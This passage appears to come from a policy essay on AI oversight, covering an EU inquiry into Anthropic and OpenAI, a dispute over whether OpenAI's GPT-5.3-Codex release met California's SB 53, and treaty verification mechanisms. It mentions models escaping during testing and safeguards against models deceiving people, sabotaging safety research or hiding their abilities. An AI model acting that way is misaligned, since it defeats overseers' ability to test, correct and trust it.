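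In October several outlets reported an EU investigation of the two companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) noted that lawyers were already disputing whether the AI Act applied. Some legal experts hold that it covers only models on the market, and these models were still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Act doesn't apply during testing but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Retesting the models could not resolve this disagreement because it is about the scope of the law.

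On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which took place in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed, as Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had filed incident reports but that her officials had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

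The Commission had apparently not opened formal proceedings by 4 December. That day Bloomberg News, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the Commission planned to open them against both companies as early as that month (Newpost's *Bloomberg*, 2026, relaying Reuters). Any proceedings will probably take a long time. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, the Commission had reached 20 preliminary findings of breach since 2023 but fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. The Commission says this is because its decisions have to hold up in court.

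### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In California, an outside group made the accusation. SB 53, a state law in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks and chose the rating as a precaution.

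The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, then alleged that the release had broken the law, as Nolan (2026) describes in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. For models with high cybersecurity risk, OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

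OpenAI replied that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said its safety report on the model had clarified the meaning. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

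OpenAI also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts had confirmed this. But the company has no definitive test for long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked this ability, since an older and weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI used a low test result as a defence, and its critics made the familiar objection that a low result does little to prove a model lacks an ability.

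A court could settle what the framework means by reading it, but to judge the model's autonomy it would need the proxy tests, their scores and a record of how hard the testers had tried. The Midas Project can't demand these, and only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No lawsuit, penalty or ruling appears to have followed by early December 2026, so the allegation remains unproven and OpenAI has not been cleared. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI later asked the state to strengthen the law, but that request doesn't admit a breach.

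### What works without a court

Much of this would work between governments that agree to it in advance. Without needing a judge, they can exchange fingerprints, seal a copy of each declared model, name cleared experts and referee laboratories, and promise an accused state time to reply before anyone publishes a finding. The California dispute also gives negotiators good reason to try their wording on difficult cases before they sign, because a second test can't settle whether one condition was meant to depend on another.

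Compelled access is harder to reproduce. A company gives the Commission its weights because it wants to sell in Europe and would face fines if it refused. Athletes accept the Court of Arbitration for Sport because they otherwise can't compete at the highest level. A powerful state usually has no comparable reason to open its data centres, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case against it only if it has consented. Negotiators could write that consent into the treaty, before any party knows whether it will be the accuser or the accused.

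The parties could also give a standing panel authority over the inspectorate, which governments may find easier to accept than authority over themselves. The panel could order a retest, strike out faulty tasks and make the inspectorate withdraw a score. It could not force the accused state to hand over its half of the key to the sealed copy, or stop the accuser from repeating a withdrawn score in public. The parties can reduce the risk of the accused withholding its half of the key by giving that half to a neutral custodian when they seal the copy.
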